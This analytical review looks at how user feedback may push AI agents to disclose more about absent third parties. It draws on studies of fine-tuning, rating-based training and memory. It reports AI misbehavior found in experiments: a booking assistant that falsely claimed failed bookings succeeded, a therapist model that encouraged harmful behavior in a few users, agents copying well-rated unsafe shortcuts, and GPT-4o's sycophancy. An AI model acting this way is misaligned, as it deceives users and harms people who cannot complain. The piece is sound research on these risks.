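She might not object even if she read it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave each of 300 Americans one of six everyday writing tasks, such as answering a friend's message. Participants wrote their own version, then read one by a language-model agent that contained information general norms would keep out. They could answer that they preferred their own draft, preferred the agent's, or thought both looked good. The survey did not mention privacy until they had chosen, when it pointed out the sensitive items and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one.

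On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. Their final choices disclosed 55.0%, or 38.4% if "both look good" does not count as accepting the agent's draft. Many people had therefore approved disclosures that they rated as harmful a few minutes later. Of the 64 participants who most clearly did this, 56.2% had praised the agent's draft for its detail.

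In one task, the user was helping a friend with a job opportunity, and the agent's draft revealed another candidate's personal trauma. Participants who wrote that message themselves almost always left the trauma out. Their drafts disclosed 3% of what they considered harmful and 5% of what general norms protect. They evidently knew how to treat the other candidate, but people applied that knowledge much more reliably when writing than when reviewing an agent's work. The researchers deliberately chose agent drafts that contained every sensitive item, so the study shows how well people review drafts, not how often agents leak. If anything, it overstates how well users review drafts, because writing one first probably made participants more attentive than a busy user would be.

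Since Daniel usually cannot complain either, most omissions have someone ready to report them and most leaks about other people do not.

The agent then adapts to these reports. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal agents, an assistant has to infer what a user wants only from what she asks for, accepts, rejects or corrects. This is a sensible way to learn about her, but the assistant learns what Daniel wants only if she passes it on. A model trained on ratings can also learn to exploit what the raters do not see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar push in agents with memory, which became less safe over successive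 rounds when simulated users punished burdensome caution. The same thing could happen in Maria's office even if nobody there is careless or unkind.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how strong the push could be. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that in 200 of every 1,000 messages, the agent misjudges what to say about someone other than the user. Its openness, *t*, runs from 0 to 1 and sets the share of these mistakes that are leaks, so there are 200*t* leaks and 200(1 − *t*) omissions. Users complain about 30% of the omissions, and someone complains about 2% of the leaks. Each complaint about an omission raises *t* slightly, and each complaint about a leak lowers it by the same amount.

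The agent therefore receives 0.30 × 200(1 − *t*) = 60(1 − *t*) complaints about omissions and 0.02 × 200*t* = 4*t* about leaks. Adaptation stops when the two are equal:

60(1 − *t*) = 4*t*, so *t* = 60/64 = 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94.

Below that point, complaints about omissions outnumber complaints about leaks and push *t* up, while above it, complaints about leaks push *t* back down. The table shows where an agent that starts at *t* = 0.5 ends up for three rates at which leaks lead to complaints.

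| Leaks that come back as complaints | Stage | Openness *t* | Omissions | Leaks | Total complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Start | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 32 |
| 2% | End | 0.94 | 12.5 | 187.5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | Start | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 10% | End | 0.75 | 50 | 150 | 30 |
| 30% | Start and end | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

With 2% reporting, leaks nearly double while complaints fall by more than three quarters. An operator who tracks complaints would conclude that the agent had improved greatly. The agent makes fifteen leaks for every omission, but the remaining complaints are split equally, with 3.75 about each, so the operator might also think it has found the right balance.

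More generally, if a share *a* of omissions and a share *b* of leaks lead to complaints, *t* settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*), which depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If an operator doubled both shares by making the feedback button bigger, complaints would double but the number of leaks would stay the same.

The resting point also depends on how the agent adapts. Suppose an operator tuned it to minimize total complaints instead of letting each complaint adjust it. The total would be 60(1 − *t*) + 4*t* = 60 − 56*t*, which is lowest at *t* = 1, so the agent would leak in all 200 cases and draw only 4 complaints. Raising the reporting of leaks to 10% would not help, because the total would still be lowest at *t* = 1.

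Equal reporting would remove the bias toward sharing, but it would not lead the agent to the right level of openness. If 30% of each kind of mistake is reported, *t* stays at 0.5 whether a leak gets Daniel fired or only embarrasses him, because the model counts complaints without weighting them by harm. If a typical leak does four times as much harm as a typical omission, every step in this model that replaces an omission with a leak increases the total harm, so the agent should stay near *t* = 0. If omissions do more harm, it should be near *t* = 1.

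Users also complain when the agent was right to withhold information. An email that left out Daniel's illness may have annoyed the client even though the omission was right. If such complaints also raise *t*, the agent will share too much even if users report real omissions and real leaks equally often.

The model fixes the number of mistakes at 200, which is pessimistic because a good correction can teach an agent to make fewer of both kinds. For example, Maria might show it that a client mostly wants a firm new date, which it can give without mentioning Daniel. Learning from users therefore doesn't have to cause drift. Drift becomes likely when a complaint pushes the agent to share more and nothing in the feedback shows it which things to share.

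### How much users care about other people's privacy

The model's assumption that few leaks are reported is the most open to challenge, since people often do look after their friends and colleagues. Pu and Grossklags (2015), in *Using Conjoint Analysis to Investigate the Value of Interdependent Privacy*, tried to measure this concern in dollars. They asked participants to rank nine versions of a social app that differed in cost, popularity among friends, and how much data it collected about the user and the user's friends. From 201 usable sets of rankings, they calculated that participants valued keeping the app away from their own full profile at $2.31 and away from all of their friends' full profiles at $1.56.

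These values were lower, at $2.04 and $0.98, for participants who had read that friends' data would make the app work better. Only the difference for friends was statistically significant. This matters for agents because their users nearly always want the information for something. The assistant mentions Daniel's illness because it explains the delay, and the study suggests that concern for him will be weakest when his information is useful in this way.

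Pu and Grossklags divided the total by each person's number of friends, got less than three cents per friend, and called users "privacy egoists" toward individual friends. The division is probably unjustified, because someone who would pay $1.56 to protect 300 friends might pay nearly as much to protect one who is seriously ill. The dollar values also depend on how researchers ask. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wanted 5.47 times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to protect it, compared with a typical ratio of 2.92 for other goods. A 2013 survey of 199 Facebook users by Krasnova and colleagues, which Pu and Grossklags cite against their own view, found that users were frequently more worried about their friends' data than about their own.

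Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence against the argument in *It's My Agent, Not Me*. They assigned 169 people to the role of sender, data subject or recipient and showed each of them ten scenarios. For each scenario, participants accepted or rejected nine versions of a message, which varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person discussed. In a scenario about a survivor of partner violence, the vaguest version mentioned only that "a friend" was settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing gave her name, the park where she jogged and the location of her support meeting.

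When the information was about someone other than the sender, the study found no significant difference between what senders and data subjects accepted. As messages identified the person more clearly, acceptance fell at about the same rate in both groups. Participants were also less accepting of identifying details when an AI agent would send the message. If users want roughly as much protection for others as those people want for themselves, their feedback should protect Daniel quite well.

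It may not, because the researchers highlighted the details and identifiers in each message and asked directly whether they were acceptable. Zhang and colleagues gave no such help before participants chose a draft, and many participants accepted disclosures that they later rated as harmful. Together, the two studies suggest that users let leaks through mainly because they overlook them. Indifference plays some part too, since Zhang and colleagues' participants generally rated disclosures about others as less harmful than disclosures about themselves. If the main problem is attention, though, a better review screen could lead users to report considerably more leaks.

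Even an attentive user can be wrong about what a particular person wants. In Guo and colleagues' study, two people who judged the same scenario in the same role agreed on only 59% of the message versions on average, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Maria and Daniel may therefore disagree even if senders and data subjects want the same things as groups.

A user's concern for her own privacy is also a poor guide to her concern for other people's. In *A Psychometric Scale to Measure Individuals' Value of Other People's Privacy (VOPP)*, Hasan, Weil and colleagues (2023) developed a 13-item questionnaire on how much importance people give to protecting others' information. Scores correlated only weakly with people's concern about their own privacy (0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation). An agent that learns to be discreet with a private user's information may therefore have learned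 nothing about how she would treat her colleagues' information. Reminding users about other people's privacy does not always help either. Hasan and colleagues cite a photo-sharing experiment by Amon and colleagues in which prompting people to think about the privacy of those pictured made them more willing to post the photos.

### When leaks come back to users and operators

Sometimes a leak also hurts the user. The client might send Daniel a get-well message, Daniel might ask Maria how the client knew, and Maria, embarrassed, might tell the assistant never to do that again. This is most likely in small groups where everyone knows each other. But the correction may come weeks after the leak, and Maria has to connect the leak with a note she asked the assistant to save in the spring. Even if such episodes raised the share of leaks reported from 2% to 10%, the model agent would still settle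 at 0.75 and leak in 150 cases.

Users who notice leaks may also leave instead of complaining. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 85 participants rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Their median trust in the agent fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale after they saw the draft and the researchers explained what it disclosed. If people like them stop using an agent, the remaining feedback will come from more tolerant users. The operator will see the cancellations but may not learn the reason for them.

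Operators have their own reasons to be cautious, since a single lawsuit or newspaper story can harm them more than many dissatisfied users. Unlike complaints, this pressure can lead an operator to act before any leak happens. For example, it might enforce in code a rule that the agent never tells outsiders about an employee's health. Maria's complaints would then have no effect on that kind of disclosure, however many she made.

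But fear of scandal will protect some information better than other information. Operators have good reason to write rules about medical records and card numbers, and much less reason to write one about a colleague's divorce or job search. The agents in the AgentCIScope benchmark already leaked card details far less often than personal preferences, which fits this pattern, though the benchmark doesn't show why. A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who knows what happened, and Daniel, unlike Mary Fairhurst, doesn't know.

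Some principals complain about oversharing, which pushes the agent toward sharing less. *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* (2025) treats users' feedback as the main source of truth about what they consider private. In one of its examples, a user says "That's private" after a robot comments on a personal conversation. Some of the simulated users in *Why Bother Me Again?* also ask the assistant to check with them before it sends a message to someone else.

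Maria's wish to protect her own information helps Daniel if it makes the agent more careful with everyone's information, but not if the agent learns to treat hers separately. Suppose that leaks about Maria lead to complaints as often as omissions do, while leaks about others lead to complaints 2% of the time. Openness would settle at 0.5 for information about her and at 0.94 for information about everyone else. An operator who looked only at the average, 0.72, would underestimate how readily the agent shares other people's information.

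### Where drift should be weak, absent or reversed

If the argument is right, drift toward sharing should be strongest where an agent writes to outsiders about people the user hardly knows, and where it sends messages without review. Those people rarely find out what was shared, and the user has little reason to check. The drift should be weak in a close team whose members see each other's correspondence, and in products that highlight what a draft reveals about others before the user approves it.

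Drift should not occur where feedback cannot change what the agent discloses about other people, for instance because the operator has fixed those rules in code. The agent may still leak, but complaints will not make it leak more. Drift should also not occur where corrections teach the agent to tell when to share and when to withhold, so that leaks and omissions both decrease.

The push should reverse where a leak harms the principal more than an omission does. A law firm or clinic may lose clients over one careless message, and a professional may lose their license. If 60% of leaks and 30% of omissions led to complaints, the model agent would settle at 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33. A professional setting alone is not enough to reverse the push. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants had to write a Facebook post in the role of a therapist. The participant, who risked nothing by playing the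 part, named the patient, included all the sensitive details and misstated how long the patient had been sober.

Excessive caution can hurt absent people too. A clinic's agent that has learned to withhold information whenever it is in doubt may leave a patient's drug allergy out of a referral letter. The patient never sees the letter, so they are no better placed to complain about the omission than Daniel was about the leak.

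## What experiments show about privacy after adaptation

Nobody seems to have followed an agent through months of complaints from real users and counted what it told outsiders about people like Daniel. Researchers have instead studied parts of that process by fine-tuning models on helpful conversations, training them on simulated users' ratings, or storing past successes in their memories. Much of this work measures something other than privacy.

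### Fine-tuning on helpful conversations

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary fine-tuning, with no attacker involved, could damage a model's judgment about what to share. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 3,000 office-assistant exchanges about tasks such as scheduling and finding documents. Each request came with two replies that were supposed to complete the task equally well. In the helpful version, the assistant decides which of the emails, files and logs it can access are relevant, and uses them. In the control version, it asks the user before using anything from elsewhere. In one exchange, a user wants a reminder about their last appointment. Both replies give the doctor, the date and the time, but the helpful one adds that the user had been discussing back pain and that the assistant has found some articles about it.

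The researchers fine-tuned copies of six models on each version. They then tested the copies on PrivacyLens, in which an agent is partway through a task, and on 100 scenarios from CIMemories, in which an assistant has a long memory of its user. The table gives the percentage of PrivacyLens scenarios that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After helpful data | After control data |
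|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

On average, the helpful models lost 70.2% of their original accuracy, and GPT-4o mini lost 98.1%. On CIMemories the average loss was about 15%. In Goel and colleagues' own PrivacyLens scores, three of the six control models lost between 14% and 17%, which doesn't support the loss of under 1.5% that they report for the controls. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on office dialogues, regardless of how the assistant behaves in them. Every helpful model still scored at least 26 percentage points below its control, a very large effect for 3,000 short examples.

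In the PrivacyLens test, the models read what the agent had done so far and answered yes or no to whether it could acceptably include the data subject's information in its next message. The right answer was always no. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 1.6% means that GPT-4o mini answered yes to nearly everything. It may have lost the ability to tell good disclosures from bad ones, as the researchers believe, or it may have kept some of that ability and become much more willing to say yes. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no appropriate disclosures. The models also only answered questions and did not write any messages, and earlier work with PrivacyLens found that models' answers did not reliably predict their actions. On CIMemories, where the models did write messages, the loss was far smaller.

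The helpful data were also less innocent than the paper's subtitle implies by calling the fine-tuning "benign". Goel and colleagues argue that the replies contain no explicit privacy violations, since a personal assistant may use its user's files. But in their instructions to GPT-4o mini, they called these replies "degraded", asked for intrusions that looked like personalization or efficiency, and required a note on which privacy norm each one broke. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer trains a model on intrusions that pass for good service. That may be the more relevant case for Maria's office, where the email about Daniel's illness could enter the training data as part of a session that the user accepted.

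Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on existing datasets that weren't written to be intrusive. After training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations, GPT-4o mini lost 24.3% of its PrivacyLens accuracy and GPT-4.1 mini lost 20.4%. Training on real customer-support conversations from Twitter lowered their accuracy by 17.1% and 18.9%, respectively. The control, a set of grade-school math problems called GSM8K, changed accuracy by only 1.7%. So harmless data can weaken a model's privacy judgment, though by much less than the synthetic helpful data did.

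An operator who ran only standard tests before releasing an update would not have detected the change. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out malicious requests, the scores of the empathetic and customer-support models changed by at most 2%. Their scores on a test of common-sense knowledge held steady or improved.

Some of the training data that did harm had no obvious connection to privacy. When the researchers added irrelevant demographic profiles of users to the empathetic conversations, GPT-4o mini's loss grew from 24.3% to 33.3%, although the replies never misused the profiles. The same model's loss was 20.2% after training on code that prints its internal variables, as programmers do when debugging. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model learns the same habit from all these data, treating any information it can access as available for use. This is a guess, but it would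 explain why even code that doesn't mention people had this effect.

The researchers tracked which answer Llama 3 8B favored at each successive layer. In the original model, a preference for withholding private information appeared in the last layers. In the helpful version, that preference never formed, and the final layers favored disclosure. The researchers also compared the internal pattern that separated safe answers from ones that leaked information before and after fine-tuning. The privacy pattern had reversed by the final layer, while the equivalent pattern for common-sense questions hardly changed. This suggests that the damage from fine-tuning was fairly specific to privacy, though the evidence comes from 50 scenarios and one small model.

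Adding cautious examples helped only partly. GPT-4o mini still lost 65% of its accuracy when half of the training data came from the control version. An operator could not assume that a few careful sessions in its logs would make up for the careless ones.

Before using the email about Daniel, a control assistant would ask Maria, its user, and go ahead if she agreed. The other version would ask nobody, so Daniel has no say in either case. He might still benefit from the control version, because the control models kept most of their accuracy on a test that includes scenarios about other people. But how well Maria's confirmation protects him depends on her attention and judgment.

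### Training on users' approval

No one complained in any of these experiments. The models learned by imitating finished examples, as they would if an operator trained them on sessions chosen from its logs. Goel and colleagues say they have evidence only for this kind of training and that the effect might or might not appear when models learn from rewards or preferences.

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained models directly on approval from simulated users, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers adjusted the model toward the replies that users liked, then repeated the process with the new model. Harmful behavior increased in Llama 3 8B, the model they started with, which is now very old, and in Google's Gemma 2 models.

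The booking assistant experiment is the most like Maria's office, because users could not see what the assistant did with its tools. The booking system returned an error, and users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, sometimes ignored the error and asked for more details, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from traveling, which the second model was less likely to catch.

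The comparison probably understates Daniel's problem, because a traveler without a ticket finds out sooner or later and can complain then.

In another experiment, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging harmful behavior. It learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behavior, while treating everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

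An agent might similarly learn to be careful about people whose complaints reach it, such as Maria and her manager, and careless about everyone else. Williams and colleagues did not test this, because their model distinguished between users it was talking to, while Daniel appears only in a file. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that feedback would make an agent more open or more discreet about everyone equally.

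The simulated users are the main weakness of this work. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users, because repeated deployment would have been costly and, with topics like drug use, possibly unethical. They argue that a small minority of real users with these habits would be enough to cause the problem. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who rated them. This defense is reasonable for a study of manipulation but would be weaker for a study of privacy, because the push toward sharing depends on how often people notice and report leaks about someone else. A simulated user's instructions determine what it notices, so a simulation can show the effects of one-sided feedback but not how one-sided real feedback is.

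In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a more recent paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on conversations that simulated users had rated highly. Models trained on biased users' favorites became more dishonest than models trained on normal users' favorites. The gap was wider when the models only imitated the chosen conversations than when they also learned from rejected ones.

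Feedback can also make an agent more discreet. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026), a small model advises an agent at each step about what it may share. After the researchers trained this adviser on records of cases where the defense had failed, it protected private information better and in a wider range of situations. These experiments were also simulations, but the feedback came from leaks, which the researchers could see because they had built the scenarios. In Maria's office, most leaks about other people would generate no feedback.

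### Remembered successes

An agent can adapt without training by saving notes on what worked. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved strategies from them. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies available, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

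That result is hard to reconcile with one from Goel and colleagues, who put up to 256 examples of helpful conduct into a model's prompt and found no significant loss of privacy. They concluded that the damage requires a change to the model's parameters. The two studies used different models and measured different harms, and a distilled strategy may influence a model more than a sample conversation does. Still, a stored correction like Maria's could change an agent's privacy behavior less than training would, or only in cases the note clearly covers.

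Shao and colleagues also tested memories that included ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history favored reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe with the memories, compared with none without them.

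The customer-service cases are closest to Daniel's situation. An agent learns that refunds earn high ratings and begins to offer them to customers who have not asked. The customer gives the rating but the shop pays for the refund, so the feedback leaves out the party that loses. In a longer simulation of 100 rounds, the agent stayed safe until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Its safety then collapsed by round 60. If an agent's privacy behavior changed in the same way, one grateful reply from a client could matter more than complaints that build up slowly. The shop can find the refunds in its accounts, but Daniel has no such record to check.

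Liu and colleagues repeated the 40 cases with eleven newer models. In customer service, ten of the eleven gave almost no unsafe responses without the memories, but with them gave unsafe responses in at least 90% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 0% to 100%. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas, with or without memories. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had failed in most of Shao and colleagues' cases. Each area had only ten cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show that an agent can read a history of well-rated shortcuts without copying them.

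The researchers wrote the history themselves in these tests, whereas Xie and colleagues added the models' own responses to it in MemEvoBench. They gave nine models a memory that already mixed sound and misleading entries, then posed three rounds of related problems, saving each response for the next round. The benchmark has 108 requests for advice in seven areas, including privacy, and 83 tasks that require tools such as email. In half of the runs, a simulated user also reacted to each response, penalizing safe answers that had a downside for the user and praising risky shortcuts. A response counted as unsafe if it encouraged the risk, played it down or failed to warn about it.

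| Unsafe responses (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models, no feedback | 75.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Average of nine models, biased feedback | 75.4 | 84.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5 on advice, no feedback | 49 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-5 on advice, biased feedback | 49 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on advice, no feedback | 67 | 55 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on advice, biased feedback | 66 | 72 | 80 |

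The averages here come from the results for each model, because three of the averages in the paper's text do not match those results. Unsafe responses were already common in the first round, before any feedback, and the misleading memories explain only some of them. When Xie and colleagues ran a few models without any memory, three of them gave unsafe responses to between 27% and 51% of requests for advice in the first round, compared with 67% to 85% with the memories. On the tool tasks, two models did about equally badly with and without the memories. By the third round, biased feedback had added eight percentage points to the rate of unsafe responses on average. The effect was larger for some models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice became safer over the three rounds without feedback and less safe with it.

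This is the closest experimental match to the one-sided complaints in Maria's office, because the simulated users punish caution for being inconvenient. But Xie and colleagues built that bias in, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users behave this way. They also report no separate result for privacy, though the failures they describe in the tool tasks include agents passing on room numbers, phone numbers and salaries from memory as if these were ordinary background information.

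A stored preference can also make an agent say less. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes assistants that saved a wish such as "keep it brief" and later left out information that the user needed for a decision. That omission harms the user, but the same note might lead Maria's assistant to leave Daniel's illness out of an email, which would protect him by accident. The effect of a correction on absent people depends on what the correction asks for.

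### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings going wrong in a real product is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, though it had nothing to do with third parties. The new version was clearly more sycophantic than its predecessor. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

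OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company offered its explanation as an early assessment. The case is good evidence that ratings can contribute to such a shift in a deployed product, but not of how much they contributed.

The review before the release is at least as relevant to Daniel. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The people affected were using the product, and many of them could see the problem. If an update had made ChatGPT's agents share more about users' colleagues, the trial users might have liked it just as much, and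 the colleagues who could have objected would not have been in the trial.

### Results for people other than the user

To show that adaptation harms absent people in particular, researchers would have to report leaks about users separately from leaks about other people, both before and after the agent adapts.

Some of the tests already include absent third parties. In a PrivacyLens scenario that Goel and colleagues reproduce, a bank manager asks his agent to send his son savings tips for a school project. The agent finds notes about a customer, Eleanor Whitfield, whose balance has passed $500,000. The original model declined to share this information, while a model fine-tuned on empathetic conversations agreed to tell the son. When they describe the benchmark, Goel and colleagues also use a colleague's diagnosis sent to a client as their example of a violation. PrivacyLens records the data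 subject of every scenario, but they report only the total, not separate results by data subject.

The average losses were 70% on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories, which is about the user's own information. The difference in test format alone could account for this gap, because one test asked a yes-or-no question and the other had the models write messages. The results therefore don't show that other people fare worse than the user.

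Shao and colleagues describe another case involving absent people. An agent built a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone might use to identify the patients. The patients had no part in either task. But the researchers wrote this case by hand, along with a few others, to illustrate the problem, and the agent was reusing a tool, not responding to a complaint.

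Studies that consider third parties separately from users have so far not examined adaptation. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes web agents' oversharing about their users from their disclosure of information about other people, such as relatives or traveling companions. It treats disclosure about others as a distinct harm because those people never dealt with the website or agreed to anything. It studies leaks that happen when a website asks for information the user did not supply and the agent looks for it in files it had no permission to use. Hussain and colleagues observe that earlier benchmarks generally did not distinguish data about one person from data about several, but their own test covers only fixed models.

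Research on adapting agents is mostly about the user. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reviews 180 sources published up to November 10, 2026. It defines such an agent as one that serves a single user over time, and traces how a private fact about that user, such as a medical restriction, spreads from a conversation into memories, prompts and learned skills. It focuses on who might observe the fact along the way and whether the agent can later forget it. A fact about Daniel in Maria's mailbox would spread by the same routes, but he would not know to ask the agent to forget it.

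A limited search in December 2026 found no study that measures the effect of adaptation separately for users and other people. The experiments give good reason to expect that rewarding convenience can make an agent less careful, and Goel and colleagues show that privacy can decline while other safety scores stay steady. The claim that absent people lose more than users is still an inference, based on who is able to complain.

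## What is owed to people the agent does not serve

Daniel pays nothing for Maria's assistant, gives it no instructions and has no agreement with the company that makes it. The moral argument that the company owes him something anyway has four steps:

1. A disclosure can wrong the person it is about even if every principal is content with it.
2. An agent shaped only by its principals' complaints gives that person's interests weight only as far as the principals share them.
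3. The people who build and deploy the agent can foresee this.
4. They therefore owe that person a safeguard that does not depend on principals' complaints.

The argument is about what protects outsiders if adaptation hurts them more than it hurts users. Nobody has measured whether it does, and the argument does not depend on proving it.

### The user's own story

A man who reads his roommate's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out, and the wrong is no smaller if everyone he tells enjoys the stories. Contextual integrity leads to the same conclusion, because the norms under which Maria learned of Daniel's illness do not depend on how pleased she and the client are.

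But Daniel's illness is also part of Maria's life. It made her project late, and she worked two weekends to make up for it. Memoirists describe their parents, patients tell therapists about their spouses, and survivors of abuse name their abusers. If they needed permission from everyone they mentioned, few people could describe their own lives honestly, and those with the most to hide would be especially likely to refuse.

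This limits the first step but does not refute it, since the claim is only that a disclosure *can* wrong someone. How far Maria's right extends depends on how much of the story is hers and who hears it. She can tell her sister that covering for Daniel exhausted her, but a right to describe his illness to a client who mainly needs a new date is much harder to justify.

It also matters who decides to disclose the illness. If the assistant finds it in an old email and mentions it because clients have liked specific answers before, Maria has not chosen to tell anyone. But if she reads the draft, thinks about Daniel and sends it anyway, she has made the choice and bears most of the blame.

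### The decency of users

The second step is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a leak about Daniel bothers Maria a fraction *s* as much as it bothers him, where *s* is 0 if she doesn't care about him and 1 if she minds his loss as much as he does, and suppose she notices such leaks with probability *q*. An agent that learns only from her reactions will give Daniel's loss a weight of about *q* × *s*. If she cares fully but notices only one leak in ten, that weight is about 0.1, the same as if she noticed every leak but cared a tenth as much as he does.

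Most users are decent, which gives third parties some protection. Guo and colleagues' comparison of senders and data subjects suggests that *s* is often high. But *q* seems to be low, since Zhang and colleagues' participants seem to have overlooked much of what the drafts disclosed. Decency also varies between people, so Daniel's privacy depends on which colleague's mailbox holds the email. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Daniel's dependence on Maria is a very mild version of this. But everyone depends on their friends in the same way, so Pettit's argument doesn't show that Daniel is owed more than his colleagues' goodwill.

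A better objection is that no real agent is shaped only by complaints. Developers train models to handle personal information with care before anyone uses them, and some of that training lasts. For example, when shown histories of well-rated shortcuts, most other models copied the shortcuts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. An agent whose care for outsiders survives its users' complaints already has the safeguard the argument calls for. The argument therefore applies where feedback can weaken that care, as fine-tuning did in Goel and colleagues' experiments.

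### What developers can foresee

Developers have had plenty of warning. OpenAI itself said that thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) observe that alignment work has focused on the relationship between the model's provider and its user and has neglected third parties.

People normally expect precautions against a likely kind of harm before anyone has counted the victims, so a developer has a weak excuse for taking none if it is only that nobody has shown outsiders in particular to be losing out. In a 1947 opinion, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that skipping a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of a loss times its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that one message in 10,000 does $2,000 worth of harm to an absent person, which makes the expected harm 20 cents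 per message. A check that costs one cent per message and prevents a tenth of that harm saves two cents, so leaving it out would be careless. Putting a price on humiliation is crude, but the example shows that a cheap check can be justified even when harm is quite rare.

Who should have foreseen the harm depends on which part of the system each party controls. A dental practice that sets up an assistant to answer its mail can't be expected to know how models learn from ratings. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, writes about duties to users, but his rule for systems controlled by several parties also applies here. Under that rule, each party has the duties that go with its share of the control. The developer would then be responsible for how ratings change the model, and the practice for any instruction it wrote telling the assistant to give specifics.

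### The human secretary

The argument needs a further principle to get from foresight to a duty, roughly that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk for people who can't protect themselves owes them reasonable precautions. An employer and his secretary seem to be a counterexample. She reads his mail, learns from his complaints, and may become less discreet to please him, but hardly anyone thinks he owes his colleagues a special safeguard against this.

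One answer is that the secretary brings safeguards with her. She has a conscience, and she may eat lunch with Daniel. Riedl and Desai add that human agents who misbehave can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software cannot. An employer who replaces her with an assistant removes these safeguards, perhaps without ever having thought of them that way.

Another answer is that agents differ from secretaries in scale, memory and uniformity. Each difference matters, though in a complicated way.

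If a client learns about Daniel's illness, the wrong to him is no worse because the same thing happened in a thousand other offices. But scale does change what the responsible people know and what they can afford. If one message in 10,000 contains a serious leak, a secretary who sends 2,000 messages a year has about an 18% chance of causing one in that time, and her employer can reasonably hope that she won't. A company whose agents send a million messages a day should expect about a hundred serious leaks daily. A $1 million safeguard would be absurd for a single office, but for a company with ten million users it costs ten cents per user.

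A secretary with twenty years in the job also remembers a lot, but she forgets things and recalls old news only when something reminds her of it. An agent can search every email about Daniel for each new task. But an agent's messages leave a record that someone can check, and office gossip usually doesn't. A safeguard is therefore more necessary for an agent, especially one that searches across unrelated tasks, but also easier to build.

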